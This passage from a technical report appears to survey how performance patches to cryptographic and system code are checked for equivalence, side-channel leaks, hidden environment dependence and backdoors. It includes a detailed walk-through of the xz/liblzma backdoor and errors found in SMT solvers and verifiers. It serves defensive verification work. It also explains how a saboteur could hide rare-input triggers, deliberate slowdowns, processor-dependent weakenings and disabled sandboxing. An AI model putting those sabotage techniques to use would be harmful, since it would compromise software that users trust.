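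The condition misses changes in how easily an attacker can exploit a leak. Suppose the old program's traces for two secrets differ by one branch, and the new program's differ by a thousand. The patch passes because the secrets can be told apart in both programs, but the larger difference is much easier to measure.

### Leaks that compilers introduce

A performance patch can satisfy this condition in its source code and still leak after compilation. Cryptographers often avoid a branch on a secret bit c by using a mask:

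```
mask = all ones if c is 1, all zeros if c is 0
r    = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask)
```

This sets r to x or y without a branch. LLVM can recognise the pattern as a choice between two values and compile it into whichever form it estimates to be fastest. When compiling HACL*, a cryptographic library whose source code had been formally verified to be free of such leaks, some versions of LLVM produced code whose trace reveals c. The code for RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors branches on c, while the code for 32-bit ARM and MIPS processors works out the address of the chosen value and reads only from there.

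In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures, using many versions of GCC and LLVM and seven optimisation levels. They ran each cryptographic function in an emulator, a program that imitates a processor, and compared the traces from eight runs that differed only in the secret. Of 44,604 such experiments, 37,818 finished.

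Compilers had introduced leaks into five of the eight libraries: BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, HACL* and Libsodium. Of the 5,716 compiled programs, 7.5% had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% had at least one memory access that did. The leaks were more common on less popular processors, but they occurred on every architecture and at every optimisation level. The library versions tested date from March 2023, and some of their developers have since fixed the leaks.

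Small edits can bring such leaks back. Schneider and colleagues started with a masking pattern that every tested compiler had handled safely. When they made harmless-looking changes, such as moving the mask calculation into its own function, some compilers introduced a leak. A patch that only reorganises constant-time code therefore needs the same check as one that rewrites it.

A compiler may even turn the reference into patch C. *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, 2018) gives string equality as a classic example. Programmers treat it as an operation that leaks nothing, but it can become a loop that stops at the first difference.

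Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, traced the leaks to particular compiler passes. One example is a loop in BearSSL's RSA code that reads a whole table and uses a mask to keep one entry. Three LLVM passes can each add a branch to it:

1. Loop unswitching moves the choice out of the inner loop, so the program skips the loop for unwanted entries.
2. If that pass is off, vectorisation processes several numbers at once and uses a branch to make the choice.
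3. If both are off, a later pass replaces the remaining conditional move, an instruction that chooses between two values without a branch, with a branch.

Geimer and Maurice switched off all three passes in LLVM, and in GCC they switched off loop unswitching and two passes that rearrange jumps. This removed every leak the compilers had introduced into the constant-time programs in their benchmark. The average slowdown was 0.4% to 3.3%, depending on the compiler and library. Other passes may cause leaks that the benchmark did not trigger, and the tests covered only 64-bit x86 processors.

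### Secrets left in memory

Compilers can also undo a programmer's attempt to erase a secret. Deng and Namjoshi give this example:

```c
x = read_password();
use(x);
x = 0;        // clear the password
return;
```

A function that stores a password in x may overwrite x before returning, to erase the password. Nothing reads x after that last assignment, so the compiler may remove the assignment to save time. The function's results stay the same, but the password remains in memory, where an attacker who exploits another bug can find it. A performance patch that deletes the seemingly useless line by hand has the same effect.

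An ordinary refinement check accepts this change because the local variable no longer exists when the function returns. Comparing leakage traces may not catch it either, since the traces contain addresses and not values. To catch it, the check has to treat the memory the function leaves behind as visible to the attacker.

Deng and Namjoshi prove that this kind of check is much harder than checking correctness. Let R be any program, h a secret and l a variable that the attacker can read at the end:

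```
old:   R;  l = h;  l = 0
new:   R;  l = h
```

The new program reveals h if and only if R finishes, so a checker that could always detect the leak could also decide whether any program finishes, which is impossible. By contrast, checking that removing the assignment doesn't change the results takes only time polynomial in the program's size. Deng and Namjoshi therefore recommend a compiler pass that removes an assignment only if it can show that the removal is safe. A simpler rule for patches is to keep every line that clears a secret and confirm that the clearing instruction is still in the compiled code.

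### Comparing traces and running times

Since a compiler can add leaks, the most direct check is to run the compiled program. A tool like the one Schneider and colleagues built keeps the public inputs and the random numbers fixed, changes the secret, and looks for the first point where the traces differ. It can then report the function responsible.

The choice of secrets matters as much here as it does for fuzzing. Suppose a test of patch C keeps b fixed and draws eight random values of a. Each value differs from b in the first byte with probability 255/256, and patch C then stops there. The probability that all eight traces are identical is

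> (255/256)⁸ ≈ 97%

so the test will probably miss the leak. The generator from the fuzzing example, which copies one tag and changes a single byte at a random position, works much better. With 16-byte tags, two such copies produce different traces unless the changed byte is in the same place, so one pair exposes patch C with probability 15/16.

Even well-chosen secrets won't expose a leak that depends on a rare public input. For example, a saboteur could make patch A stop early only when `b` starts with the fixed value from patch B. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that comparing traces can find leaks but can't prove there are none.

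Another method is to measure the running time itself. Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026), in *FreeSBee*, time a program on one fixed input and on many random inputs, then calculate

> t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average times of the two groups, v₁ and v₂ their variances, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of measurements. They take a value of t above 4.5 as evidence that the times differ. For patch C, the fixed input should be a wrong tag whose first bytes are right, because most random tags fail at the first byte.

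Ganz and colleagues tested a door opener that decrypts messages with the AES cipher. One function multiplies two numbers and returns early if the first, which depends on the key, is zero. This happens in about one call in 256, and the program makes 144 calls for each block of data. Every fixed input they tried gave a t value above the limit of 4.5. After they removed the branch, the values were much lower, but some still exceeded the limit, which suggested that table lookups were using different parts of the cache. They then changed the program so that every lookup touched the whole table.

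Timing tests can detect effects that a leakage trace leaves out, but only on the processor that runs them. Schneider and colleagues warn that such tests also miss many leaks, because attackers can now observe much more than the total running time, sometimes down to single instructions.

### Proofs over pairs of executions

To cover all inputs, a checker can apply the product-program method to two copies of the same patch. Both copies receive the same public inputs but different secrets, and the checker tries to prove that they make the same branch decisions and use the same addresses. For patch C, a solver can find a counterexample at once:

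```
b[0] = 0,   a[0] = 0 in the first copy,   a[0] = 1 in the second copy
```

The first copy continues and the second returns. For patch A the proof is easy, because the two copies always have the same i and n, which determine every branch and address.

Conoly and colleagues avoid the second copy by proving that the trace is a function of the public inputs. For the tag comparison, they would look for a function f such that

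> for every secret s: trace(p, s) = f(p)

The same f must work for every secret. If each secret could have its own f, it could contain the secret, and the condition would allow any leak. For the reference, f(p) is the list of reads and loop decisions shown above, continued up to n. No such f exists for patch C.

*Witnessing Secure Compilation* (Namjoshi and Tabajara, 2019) extends translation validation to secrecy. The compiler supplies a witness, which relates states of the new program to states of the old one across as many executions as the security property needs. An SMT solver checks the witness step by step. If the witness is valid, every leak in the new program corresponds to a leak in the old one. Nobody has to trust the compiler, so someone writing a patch could supply a witness too.

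A proof that source code has no side-channel leaks applies to the compiled program only if the compiler preserves that property or a second check confirms it in the machine code, as the leaks in HACL* show.

### Compilers that preserve constant time

Barthe and colleagues showed how to prove that a compiler pass keeps constant-time programs constant-time. They start from an ordinary proof that the compiled program does the same as the source. They then follow two source executions and the two corresponding compiled executions side by side, and show that whenever the source executions leak the same information, the compiled ones do too. The compiled trace can differ from the source trace, so the compiler can remove or reorder instructions. They used the proof assistant Coq to check the method and its proofs for several common optimisations.

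This work assumed that every program has only one execution for each input. Conoly and colleagues removed that restriction and proved that a compiler from Bedrock2, a language similar to C, to RISC-V machine code preserves constant time. They did not need to change the compiler. Anyone who relies on the final theorem has to trust the model of RISC-V instructions, but not the compiler or the definition of Bedrock2. The proofs cover only programs that finish, and they do not extend below machine code, so the processor could still introduce leaks.

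Both methods suit programs that never branch on secrets. Rosemann, Hack and Garg (2025), in *Non-interference Preserving Optimising Compilation*, developed hyperproperty simulations, which also handle programs that do. In one of their examples, an attacker sees every value written to X:

```
if the secret bit is 1:   X = 1;  X = 2;  use X
otherwise:                X = 1;  use X;  X = 2
```

Either way, the attacker sees 1 and then 2. An optimiser can remove the first assignment from the top line and the last one from the bottom line, since nothing uses those values. The attacker then sees only 2 or only 1 and learns the secret. If the attacker could see that the program writes to X but not what value it writes, the optimised program would be safe, because it writes once in each case. Rosemann and colleagues built a framework that optimises such branches, checks whether they still look the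 same to the attacker, and switches to a more cautious optimisation if they don't.

Ganz and colleagues modified the verified compiler CompCert to remove leaks already in the source code. The programmer marks the secrets, and the compiler turns a loop like patch C's into one that always runs to the end and records whether it has found a difference. This also loses the time patch C saved by stopping early. In their simplest model, the estimated running time of the AES program rose from 64,000–106,000 cycles to about 200,000.

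Most projects use GCC or LLVM, which make no such guarantee. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a proposed function, `__builtin_ct_select`, that chooses between two values and prevents later passes from turning the choice into a branch. LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) records that the test for this function was still failing in May. The function protects only the choices written with it, so a patch that replaces it with ordinary code needs a new check.

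### Leaks outside the trace

The usual leakage trace omits several things that an attacker may be able to observe:

| What the attacker observes | Why the trace does not show it |
|---|---|
| The time taken by a single multiplication or division | The trace does not contain the numbers involved |
| Memory accesses during speculative execution | The trace follows only the path that the program really takes |
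| Power use or electromagnetic radiation | Both can depend on the values that the processor handles |

Some processors multiply or divide certain numbers faster than others. Barthe and colleagues cite a timing attack on an elliptic-curve routine that was constant-time apart from its multiplications, which ran faster on small values. Ganz and colleagues found a similar risk in their AES program after removing the branch. The shortest and longest estimated times were equal if every multiplication took five cycles, but the estimates ranged from 63,800 to 69,600 if a multiplication could take between two and seven. A checker can account for this variation by adding the operands of variable-time instructions, or at least their sizes, to the trace.

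In speculative execution, the processor predicts which way a branch will go and runs the instructions on that path before the branch condition is computed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it read may stay in the cache. An out-of-bounds read that the program would never perform in normal execution can therefore reveal a secret. Detecting this leak requires a model of execution that also follows mispredicted branches.

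Power use needs measurements on the actual device. It matters most for smart cards and other hardware that an attacker can hold.

Some guarantees also depend on the processor's settings. Tatham (2025), in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, notes that constant-time selection on Arm processors can require a mode called data-independent timing (DIT). A saboteur can use any channel the checker doesn't cover, so a reviewer should question any new division, multiplication or table lookup that uses a secret.

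### Patches that are slow on chosen inputs

A patch can also do harm through its running time without leaking anything. It may give the right answers and run fast on the benchmark but be slow on certain inputs, and an attacker who knows those inputs can use them to block a server.

Sorting provides a simple example. Suppose the reference uses merge sort, and the patch uses a quicksort that always splits the list around its first element. On a million numbers in random order, quicksort needs about 25 million comparisons on average. If the numbers are already in order, each split removes only one element, and the total is

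> 1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion

Merge sort never needs more than about 20 million comparisons. At a billion comparisons a second, the patch takes more than eight minutes on the sorted list and a fortieth of a second on the random one. An author can make this mistake honestly, so a saboteur can make it deliberately and pass it off as an accident.

A saboteur can also add a delay that only rare inputs trigger. Suppose a version of patch A repeats its comparison a trillion times whenever `b` starts with the fixed value from patch B, then returns the right answer. At a billion comparisons a second, one such message keeps a processor busy for about 17 minutes. The patch passes output comparisons and checks that require both versions to finish. It would also pass Alive2, which would exclude these inputs from its check because a trillion repeats exceed any practical loop bound.

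Tests for this problem should count executed instructions or loop iterations instead of seconds, since the counts vary much less between runs. The tester runs both versions on the same inputs and looks for inputs where the patch takes many more steps than the reference. Useful inputs include sorted lists, reversed lists and lists of equal elements for a sorting routine, and keys that all land in the same slot for a hash table. A fuzzer can search for more cases if it keeps inputs that increase the number of steps as well as those that reach new code.

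Doubling the input size shows how quickly the number of comparisons grows. On sorted lists of 1,000 and 2,000 numbers, the faulty quicksort makes 499,500 and 1,999,000 comparisons, an increase of about four times. Merge sort's count only slightly more than doubles. This test reveals the problem on lists small enough to sort in milliseconds, but it does not find rare inputs that trigger a slowdown.

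A proof can cover those as well. The checker adds a step counter to both programs and tries to prove that the patch never takes more than a stated multiple of the reference's steps. For tags of n bytes, the reference's count is n and patch A's is

> (n div 8) + (n mod 8) ≤ n

where div is division rounded down and mod gives the remainder. The version with a trillion repeats fails this check, however rare its trigger is. The work in each iteration also needs a limit, or a patch could hide a slow calculation inside a single step.

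Static timing analysis estimates a program's longest running time from its machine code. The tool that Ganz and colleagues used reconstructs the possible paths, finds limits on the number of loop iterations, estimates the time of each instruction, and then solves for the slowest path. A reviewer can compare the estimates for the patch and the reference. The tool uses a generic processor model, so its result is not a guaranteed limit. If it can't find a limit for a loop, someone has to supply one, and for an untrusted patch that should be someone other than the patch's author.

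When nobody can establish a good limit, the patch can count its steps and switch to the reference once it has used too many. The worst case is then the step limit plus the reference's running time, as long as the fast code has not changed the input. The same precautions apply to memory, since a patch that allocates gigabytes on a chosen input can also stop a server.

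## Checking behaviour that depends on the environment, and the code that is shipped

Patch D is correct on a processor without AVX-512. On one with AVX-512, it compares only the first eight bytes, so an attacker forging a 16-byte tag has to guess 64 bits instead of 128. The same tags and length can give different results on the two machines because the function also reads whether the processor supports AVX-512. A check that leaves out this hidden input cannot find the fault.

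### Hidden inputs

A program can read many things besides its arguments:

| Hidden input | How it could change the result |
|---|---|
| Processor features | Patch D compares half the tag |
| Environment variables | A library skips a check if it finds a debugging variable |
| Clock | A routine behaves differently after a certain date |
| File system | A program looks for a settings file that exists only on real servers |
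| Process name | A library acts differently inside a login server |
| Thread count | Eight threads add up numbers in a different order from one, which changes the rounding |
| Build flags | The compiler leaves some code out of the test build |
| Earlier calls | A function counts its calls and changes after the millionth |

Code can depend on its environment by accident. Red Hat's *Consider building with --disable-sandbox* records that in November 2025 the compression program xz failed on machines running the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 kernel. A developer added a workaround to xz, although the error was in the kernel.

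If e stands for everything in the environment that the programs can read, the claim behind a patch becomes

> for all allowed inputs x and all environments e: new(x, e) = old(x, e)

A million tests on one machine may cover a million values of x but only one set of processor features. A proof has the same gap if its model assumes a fixed environment. For example, if the model assumes that `cpu_has_avx512()` always returns 0, patch D is equivalent to the reference for all 2²⁵⁶ pairs of 16-byte tags, but this result doesn't cover processors with AVX-512.

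### Processor dispatch

A faster tag comparison doesn't need to read the clock or the process name, so a reviewer can reject a patch that does. It is harder to reject a patch for checking processor features, because processor makers keep adding instructions while a Linux distribution usually publishes one file for old and new machines. Fast libraries therefore contain several versions of a function and choose one when the program runs, which is called dispatch. The memcmp behind the MySQL flaw and the memcpy that broke Flash were both optimised for particular processors.

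On Linux, the C library glibc supports dispatch through ifunc, short for "indirect function". The program supplies a small function, the resolver, which returns the version to use. The loader, which prepares programs to run, calls the resolver and stores the result in a table of function addresses. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) gives an example in which the resolver chooses between two versions of an addition function by checking whether the system is 64-bit.

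But a resolver is ordinary code, so it can do anything else the program can do. It can also run before the loader makes the table read-only, which lets it change the addresses of other functions, as the backdoor in xz did.

### The xz backdoor

Many programs use xz's library, liblzma. On Debian and Fedora, these included the OpenSSH login server, because both distributions had modified it to load a library that depends on liblzma. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent their first patch, which was harmless, in 2021 and was publishing xz releases by March 2023.

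In June 2023, a contributor called Hans Jansen submitted a performance patch that used ifunc to choose a fast version of a checksum function when a program starts. Lasse Collin, xz's original maintainer, reworked the final part and Tan merged it. The change could have been an innocent optimisation, but the attack later depended on it. Two weeks afterwards, Tan switched ifunc off in the builds for OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so from then on the fuzzers tested a different build from the one users received.

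In February 2024, Tan added malicious code to the repository, disguised as compressed test files. The step that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged source code from which many distributions build. Tukaani, the project that publishes xz, confirms that this step was never in the repository and that Tan made and signed the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

*The xz attack shell script* (2024) describes how the extra step added an object file, which contains precompiled machine code, to the library. When the login server started, the checksum function's resolver ran the attacker's code. This code replaced a function the server uses to check RSA keys, so that someone with the right key could run commands without logging in. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2024-3094.

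The backdoor became active only under particular conditions, which Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, published along with his discovery:

- **During the build:** a 64-bit x86 Linux system, the GCC compiler, the GNU linker, and a Debian or RPM package build.
- **When the program started:** the login server's process name, a language setting, no terminal setting, no variables for debugging the loader, and apparently no debugger of certain kinds.

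The attacker's key was a further condition, a rare-input trigger like the fixed value in patch B. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* describes an early account of this idea, in a 1974 US Air Force report on the Multics operating system. The report raised the possibility of a "trap door" in an otherwise harmless system call that would give access to the kernel's memory when the call received one very unlikely input.

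Freund found the xz backdoor because logins on his Debian systems used too much processor time and the memory checker valgrind reported errors. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new library and 0.299 seconds without it. The slow part was a search through function names in memory, which ran when the server started. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the affected xz releases were mostly limited to pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

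### Which checks would have caught it

Any equivalence check of the June 2023 patch would have missed the backdoor, because the patch contained no malicious code. A check of the repository in February 2024 would also have missed it, because the repository did not contain the step that activated the malicious code. The table shows what the methods from the earlier sections could have found in the library that users installed.

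| Check of the installed library | Would it have exposed the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing or property tests of the checksum functions | No. The attack left their results alone |
| Alive2 or a relational proof | No. The added object file came without source code or IR |
| Leakage traces of the checksum functions | No. The harmful code ran outside them, at start-up |
| GPU-kernel checkers | No. The library is not a GPU program |
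| A search of the machine code for new calls | Probably. The resolver called a function that the compiler would normally have merged into it |
| Running time or step count of a login | Yes, if the tester started the server as the system does |

Comparing running times would have caught the backdoor before any attacker used it, because the slow search ran even without the attacker's key. A more careful attacker could have avoided the delay. Comparing the login server's outputs would have revealed the backdoor only if the test used the key, which no fuzzer could guess.

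### Making the environment an argument

A solver can check patch D if the hidden input becomes an ordinary argument of both functions:

```c
int refF(a, b, n, avx512) { return ref(a, b, n); }

int DF(a, b, n, avx512) {
    if (avx512) return A(a, b, n < 8 ? n : 8);
    return A(a, b, n);
}
```

The reference ignores the new argument. The solver may choose either value for it, and with n = 16 it finds a counterexample on any machine:

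```
avx512 = 1
a = 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00   00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
b = 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00   01 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
reference returns 0, patch D returns 1
```

This also avoids Alive2's ban on new calls. When the answer is an argument, patch D still fails, but a patch that chooses between two correct routines passes.

Another way is to prove each routine equivalent to the reference separately. The result is then the same whichever routine the dispatcher chooses, so the check does not depend on how it chooses. Someone still has to show that the dispatcher does nothing except choose, and that it never chooses a routine whose instructions the processor lacks, because the program would crash.

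Some hidden inputs change while the program runs. If a patch reads the clock twice, the model needs a separate variable for each reading, perhaps with the condition that the second is no earlier than the first. A single variable would hide any fault that appears only when the two readings differ. The list of possible responses from files and network connections soon becomes too long to model, so it is easier to forbid patches that use them.

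### Restricting what a patch may use

A strict project can reject any performance patch that contains a function call, system access or inline assembly (processor instructions written directly into C code) that the reference lacks. Inline assembly needs its own rule because a single instruction can read the processor's features or cycle counter without calling any function. Reviewers should look for such instructions in the compiled code as well as the source.

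A patch can also do harm by removing a call. xz uses Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can access, to contain the damage from an attack. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that Tan changed the build system to disable it silently. Tukaani's review of the commits found a stray full stop in a small program that the build compiles to check for Landlock. Because of the full stop, the program never compiled, so the build always left Landlock out.

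Compression and decompression still gave the same results. A reviewer could have noticed the change by comparing the features the build enabled before and after it, or the system calls the two versions made.

Processor dispatch needs an exception to the ban on new calls. One solution is to keep the dispatcher in a single trusted place and let patches supply only the routines. *Maybe we should get rid of ifuncs*, a proposal on glibc's mailing list, would have each program list its versions of a function with the processor features they require, from the most demanding to the least. The loader would take the first version that the processor supports. With the usual security settings, no code from the program could run before the table of addresses became read-only, which would block the method that the xz attack used.

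A project can also decide against dispatch, as xz did when it removed its ifunc code in version 5.6.2. According to the release notes, which openSUSE reproduces, the speed gain was too small to justify the complexity, and the removal was not for security reasons. If the maintainers had measured the gain in 2023, they might have refused the patch on which the attack depended.

### Testing every branch

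If a patch uses dispatch, the tests should call each routine directly as well as through the dispatcher. A direct call to patch D's eight-byte comparison can expose the fault on any processor. A routine that actually contains AVX-512 instructions needs a processor that supports them, or an emulator.

Testers can also hide a processor feature from the dispatcher, for example with glibc's GLIBC_TUNABLES setting. The result is not always the same as on a processor without the feature. Red Hat's bug tracker describes a crash that occurs when this setting is used to hide the XSAVEC instruction, but a developer's tests and analysis found that the crash does not occur on processors that really lack it. A forced branch can therefore fail in a way no user would see, and it may also miss a fault that appears only on a processor without the feature.

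Running the tests on several machines helps only if the machines differ in the right way. Suppose that one user in five has a processor with AVX-512. The chance that ten randomly chosen machines all lack it is

> 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

so patch D could easily pass on all ten. Two machines are enough if the tester reads the dispatch code and picks one for each branch. Variety is still useful against honest mistakes that nobody has thought of. Version 5.6.0 of xz crashed on the Gentoo distribution, where the backdoor was not present, and the *Timeline* attributes this to an ordinary bug in the new ifunc code.

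### Code that detects a test

The conditions in the xz backdoor also made it hard to study. When Freund first started the login server by hand, the delay disappeared, because his terminal had set an environment variable that the server does not normally have. He had to clear the environment to see the delay again.

If a program is deterministic and reads the same values in a test as in real use, it behaves the same in both. Testers can use this by removing the differences:

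- Test the file that users will install, not a special build. The OSS-Fuzz builds of xz left out the ifunc code.
- Start the program as the system starts it, with the same name, user and environment variables.
- Observe it from outside where possible. Freund recorded the branches with a tracing feature of Intel processors, which showed where a run with the backdoor active departed from one without it.
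- Mix test inputs with recorded real ones, so that the program cannot identify a test by its zero-filled tags or round lengths.

The clock will always show a later time after release than it did during testing. Setting the test clock forward by a year or two exposes a change in behaviour that starts on a fixed date in that period and then persists, but not one that lasts a single day. Denying the patch any access to the time is safer.

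These measures don't help with a trigger that only the attacker can supply, such as patch B's fixed value.

### From IR to machine code

Alive2's proofs cover only LLVM IR. The part of LLVM that turns IR into machine code, called the backend, has about a million lines of C++ and does many optimisations of its own. Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025), in *Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend*, present arm-tv, which checks this step for 64-bit ARM processors one function at a time:

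1. It runs LLVM's backend on the function to get ARM assembly code.
2. It translates the assembly back into IR, with variables standing for the processor's registers, flags and stack.
3. It simplifies this IR with LLVM's own optimiser.
4. It uses a modified version of Alive2 to check that the result refines the original IR.

In the second step, arm-tv gives an arbitrary value to every register whose contents the function must not rely on. The solver can then pick a value that exposes a bug, whereas a test might run with a harmless zero there. The tool also checks rules for calls between functions, for example that a function restores the registers it must preserve.

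Refinement is transitive, so if the new IR refines the old IR and the machine code refines the new IR, the machine code also refines the old IR. Alive2 can check the patch and arm-tv can check its compilation, provided both checks use the same IR and the same preconditions.

One of the bugs that arm-tv found closely resembles a faulty performance patch. The IR loaded 16 bytes from memory, replaced the byte at position i, and stored all 16 again. The backend reduced this to a single instruction that wrote one byte at address p + i. For i from 0 to 15, the two gave the same result. For a larger i, the IR stored a useless value in the 16 bytes, but the machine code overwrote other memory, which an attacker might have been able to exploit. LLVM now keeps only the lowest four bits of i, so the write stays within the 16 bytes.

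Berger and colleagues found 45 such bugs between April 2022 and July 2025, mostly by running arm-tv on code from fuzzers, and LLVM's developers have fixed 39. They found none in the 87,738 functions from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of benchmark programs. But with a limit of ten minutes for each function, 40% of those checks timed out, compared with 3.1% for the functions in LLVM's own tests. The SPEC functions timed out more often because they are larger and use pointers more heavily.

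Briles and Regehr (2025), in *Translation validation for LLVM’s RISC-V Backend*, extend the method to another type of processor. One of their examples counts the zeros at the end of a 7-bit number and returns 0 if the whole number is zero. The machine code avoids a branch by setting an eighth bit, counting, and keeping only the bits of the count that are also set in 6:

```
input 2 = 0000010 in binary
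IR:             one zero at the end          returns 1
machine code:   count is 1, and 1 AND 6 = 0  returns 0
```

The same trick works for 8-bit numbers, where it uses 7 instead of 6, because 7 is 111 in binary and leaves every count from 0 to 7 unchanged. The trick fails for widths that are not a power of two.

arm-tv doesn't support inline assembly, loops without a bound, or reasoning about several threads at once. Berger and colleagues also deliberately left out the instructions that report processor features, so the ARM equivalent of patch D needs the extra argument here too. The tool does not compare leakage traces, so it misses timing leaks that the compiler introduces. Finally, it reads assembly code before the linker joins the pieces of the program together, and so it would never have seen the object file that the xz attack added.

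seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein extended this proof to the finished binary. They used a formal model of the ARM processor to translate the linked binary into logical functions, then used SMT solvers to show that each function refines its C counterpart. This covered about 9,500 lines of C compiled by an unmodified GCC at a low optimisation level, and most of the kernel at the next level up. It left out the hand-written assembly code and the accesses that control hardware. This kind of check covers the linker's work and should also reveal machine code that has no C counterpart.

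### From the source code to the installed file

Most projects have no such proof, but they can at least confirm that the file they distribute comes from the source code they reviewed. According to heise's *Debian 14*, a package is reproducible if building the same source code in the same environment always produces an identical file, bit for bit. Anyone can then rebuild the package and compare the files. Debian's *bits from the release team* (May 2026) announced that new packages that fail this test can no longer enter "testing", the collection from which Debian makes its next release, and that existing reproducible packages must remain reproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98% of builds for that release already passed.

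Rebuilding a package and comparing the results protects against a build machine that secretly adds code. It would not have caught the xz backdoor, because anyone who rebuilt the package from the same archive under the same conditions would have added the same object file. Malka proposes building the program twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. Comparing the two sets of source files is less useful, because archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, such as manuals and build scripts.

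When Malka tried this on the version with the backdoor, the two libraries were identical. His distribution, NixOS, does not build Debian or RPM packages, so the backdoor had stayed inactive. After he set the variable that marks an RPM build, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. The check therefore has to run under the same conditions as the real build, just as tests of patch D need the right processor.

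Such a comparison works only for programs whose builds are reproducible. Malka rebuilt NixOS's basic tools from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023. The xz builds were reproducible every time, but the GCC builds consistently weren't until 2021. Distributions can also build from the repository instead of the archive, as Arch Linux began doing for xz the day before Freund's announcement.

A malicious compiler could defeat all these comparisons. In his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to the programs it builds and inserts its own malicious code whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The compiler's source code would look clean, and every rebuild with that compiler would give the same infected file.

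David A. Wheeler's method for detecting this, diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T an independent compiler that can also compile s:

```
A compiles s    →  file 1
T compiles s    →  compiler B
B compiles s    →  file 2
```

A and B usually contain different machine code, because different compilers produced them. But if A has no backdoor, both do what s specifies, so they should translate s into the same file. If A inserts a backdoor, it appears only in file 1. The check still works if T has faults or backdoors of its own, as long as they don't affect the result in the same way as A's.

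The method requires compilation to be deterministic, or the files will differ for harmless reasons. Matching files show only that the compiler corresponds to its source code s, so a backdoor written openly in s would go undetected.

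## Errors in the checker, and its use as a training reward

A checker is also a program, so it can be wrong. Maintainers can catch a false report of a difference by running both programs on the counterexample, but a false report of equivalence comes with no counterexample to run.

The trusted computing base of a verdict is everything that must be correct for the verdict to be trustworthy. For a check with an SMT solver, it has five parts. For each part, the table gives an error that would let through patch B, the tag comparison that also accepts one fixed value.

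| Part | What it does | An error that lets patch B pass |
|---|---|---|
| Language semantics | Defines what each instruction does | It makes the test for the fixed value always false |
| Translator | Turns both programs into a formula | It leaves out the line that returns 1 |
| Solver | Looks for a solution | It misses the solution and reports that none exists |
| Harness | Runs the check and reports the verdict | It prints "equivalent" after a timeout |
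| Reference | Defines the right answer | Someone has already added the fixed value to it |

### Errors found in each part

LLVM's manual, which defines its IR in English, did not make clear how the `select` instruction treats poison values. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible readings and found that different parts of the compiler relied on different ones, so LLVM compiled some programs wrongly. The developers had to agree on one reading before anyone could say which optimisations were correct. In all, the work on Alive2 led to eight patches to the manual.

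Translators make mistakes when they read their input. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers, a formula can define several names at once, such as x = 2 and y = x. The new y should then get the old value of x. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that the solvers Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 used the new value instead, and so reported "no solution" for a formula that has one. It also lists three bugs in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each lets an ordinary program prove a false statement because Verus sends the solver the wrong query, even though the solver handles that query correctly.

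Solvers also give wrong answers to the right question. While building Alive2, Lopes and colleagues came across six soundness bugs in Z3. *Once4All* (2025) describes a fuzzer that found three more in Z3 and one in cvc5. In November 2026, Philipp reported that Z3 found no solution to this problem about finite sets:

```
B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3},  0 is in B,  and B ∪ B has four elements
```

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution. Alive2 does not use this part of Z3, but the example shows that even a simple question can get a wrong answer.

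An error in the harness can make a correct check report the wrong result. In Lean versions before 4.20, one command could report success without producing a proof that had passed the normal check, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). Philipp deliberately swapped two exit calls in a checker that Verus had verified. The altered checker still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

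The reference can be wrong as well, as Lim and Nagarakatte's first version of ChaCha20 was.

### Certificates for a solver's answer

A solver can justify the answer "no solution" with a certificate, a list of small steps that another program can check. Take four conditions on two true-or-false variables:

```
1:  x or y
2:  x or not y
3:  not x or y
4:  not x or not y
```

No values satisfy all four. In the format LRAT, each step of the certificate names the earlier lines it depends on:

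```
5:  x                from lines 1 and 2
6:  contradiction    from lines 5, 3 and 4
```

To check line 5, suppose x is false. Line 1 then requires y to be true, and line 2 requires y to be false, so x must be true. For line 6, x is true, so line 3 requires y to be true and line 4 requires y to be false.

The checker follows the named lines instead of searching, so it can be small enough for people to prove it correct. Nobody has to trust the solver, because the checker rejects any wrong step.

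Philipp extended Z3 to produce certificates, and AI agents wrote the checkers and the proofs of their correctness. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers Verus needed for 20 Rust packages, including the checkers' own code. Checking took about as long as the verification itself. The certificate format covers the kinds of formula these packages needed. It does not support the solver's theory of arrays, which Alive2 uses to represent memory, so it would not cover most of Alive2's queries.

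A certificate also can't show that the solver solved the right problem. An input file can add an assumption and later withdraw it. The solver Sundance ignored the withdrawal and produced a proof of a contradiction that depended on the withdrawn assumption. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because it was a correct proof about a different problem. A checker therefore has to read the original input itself.

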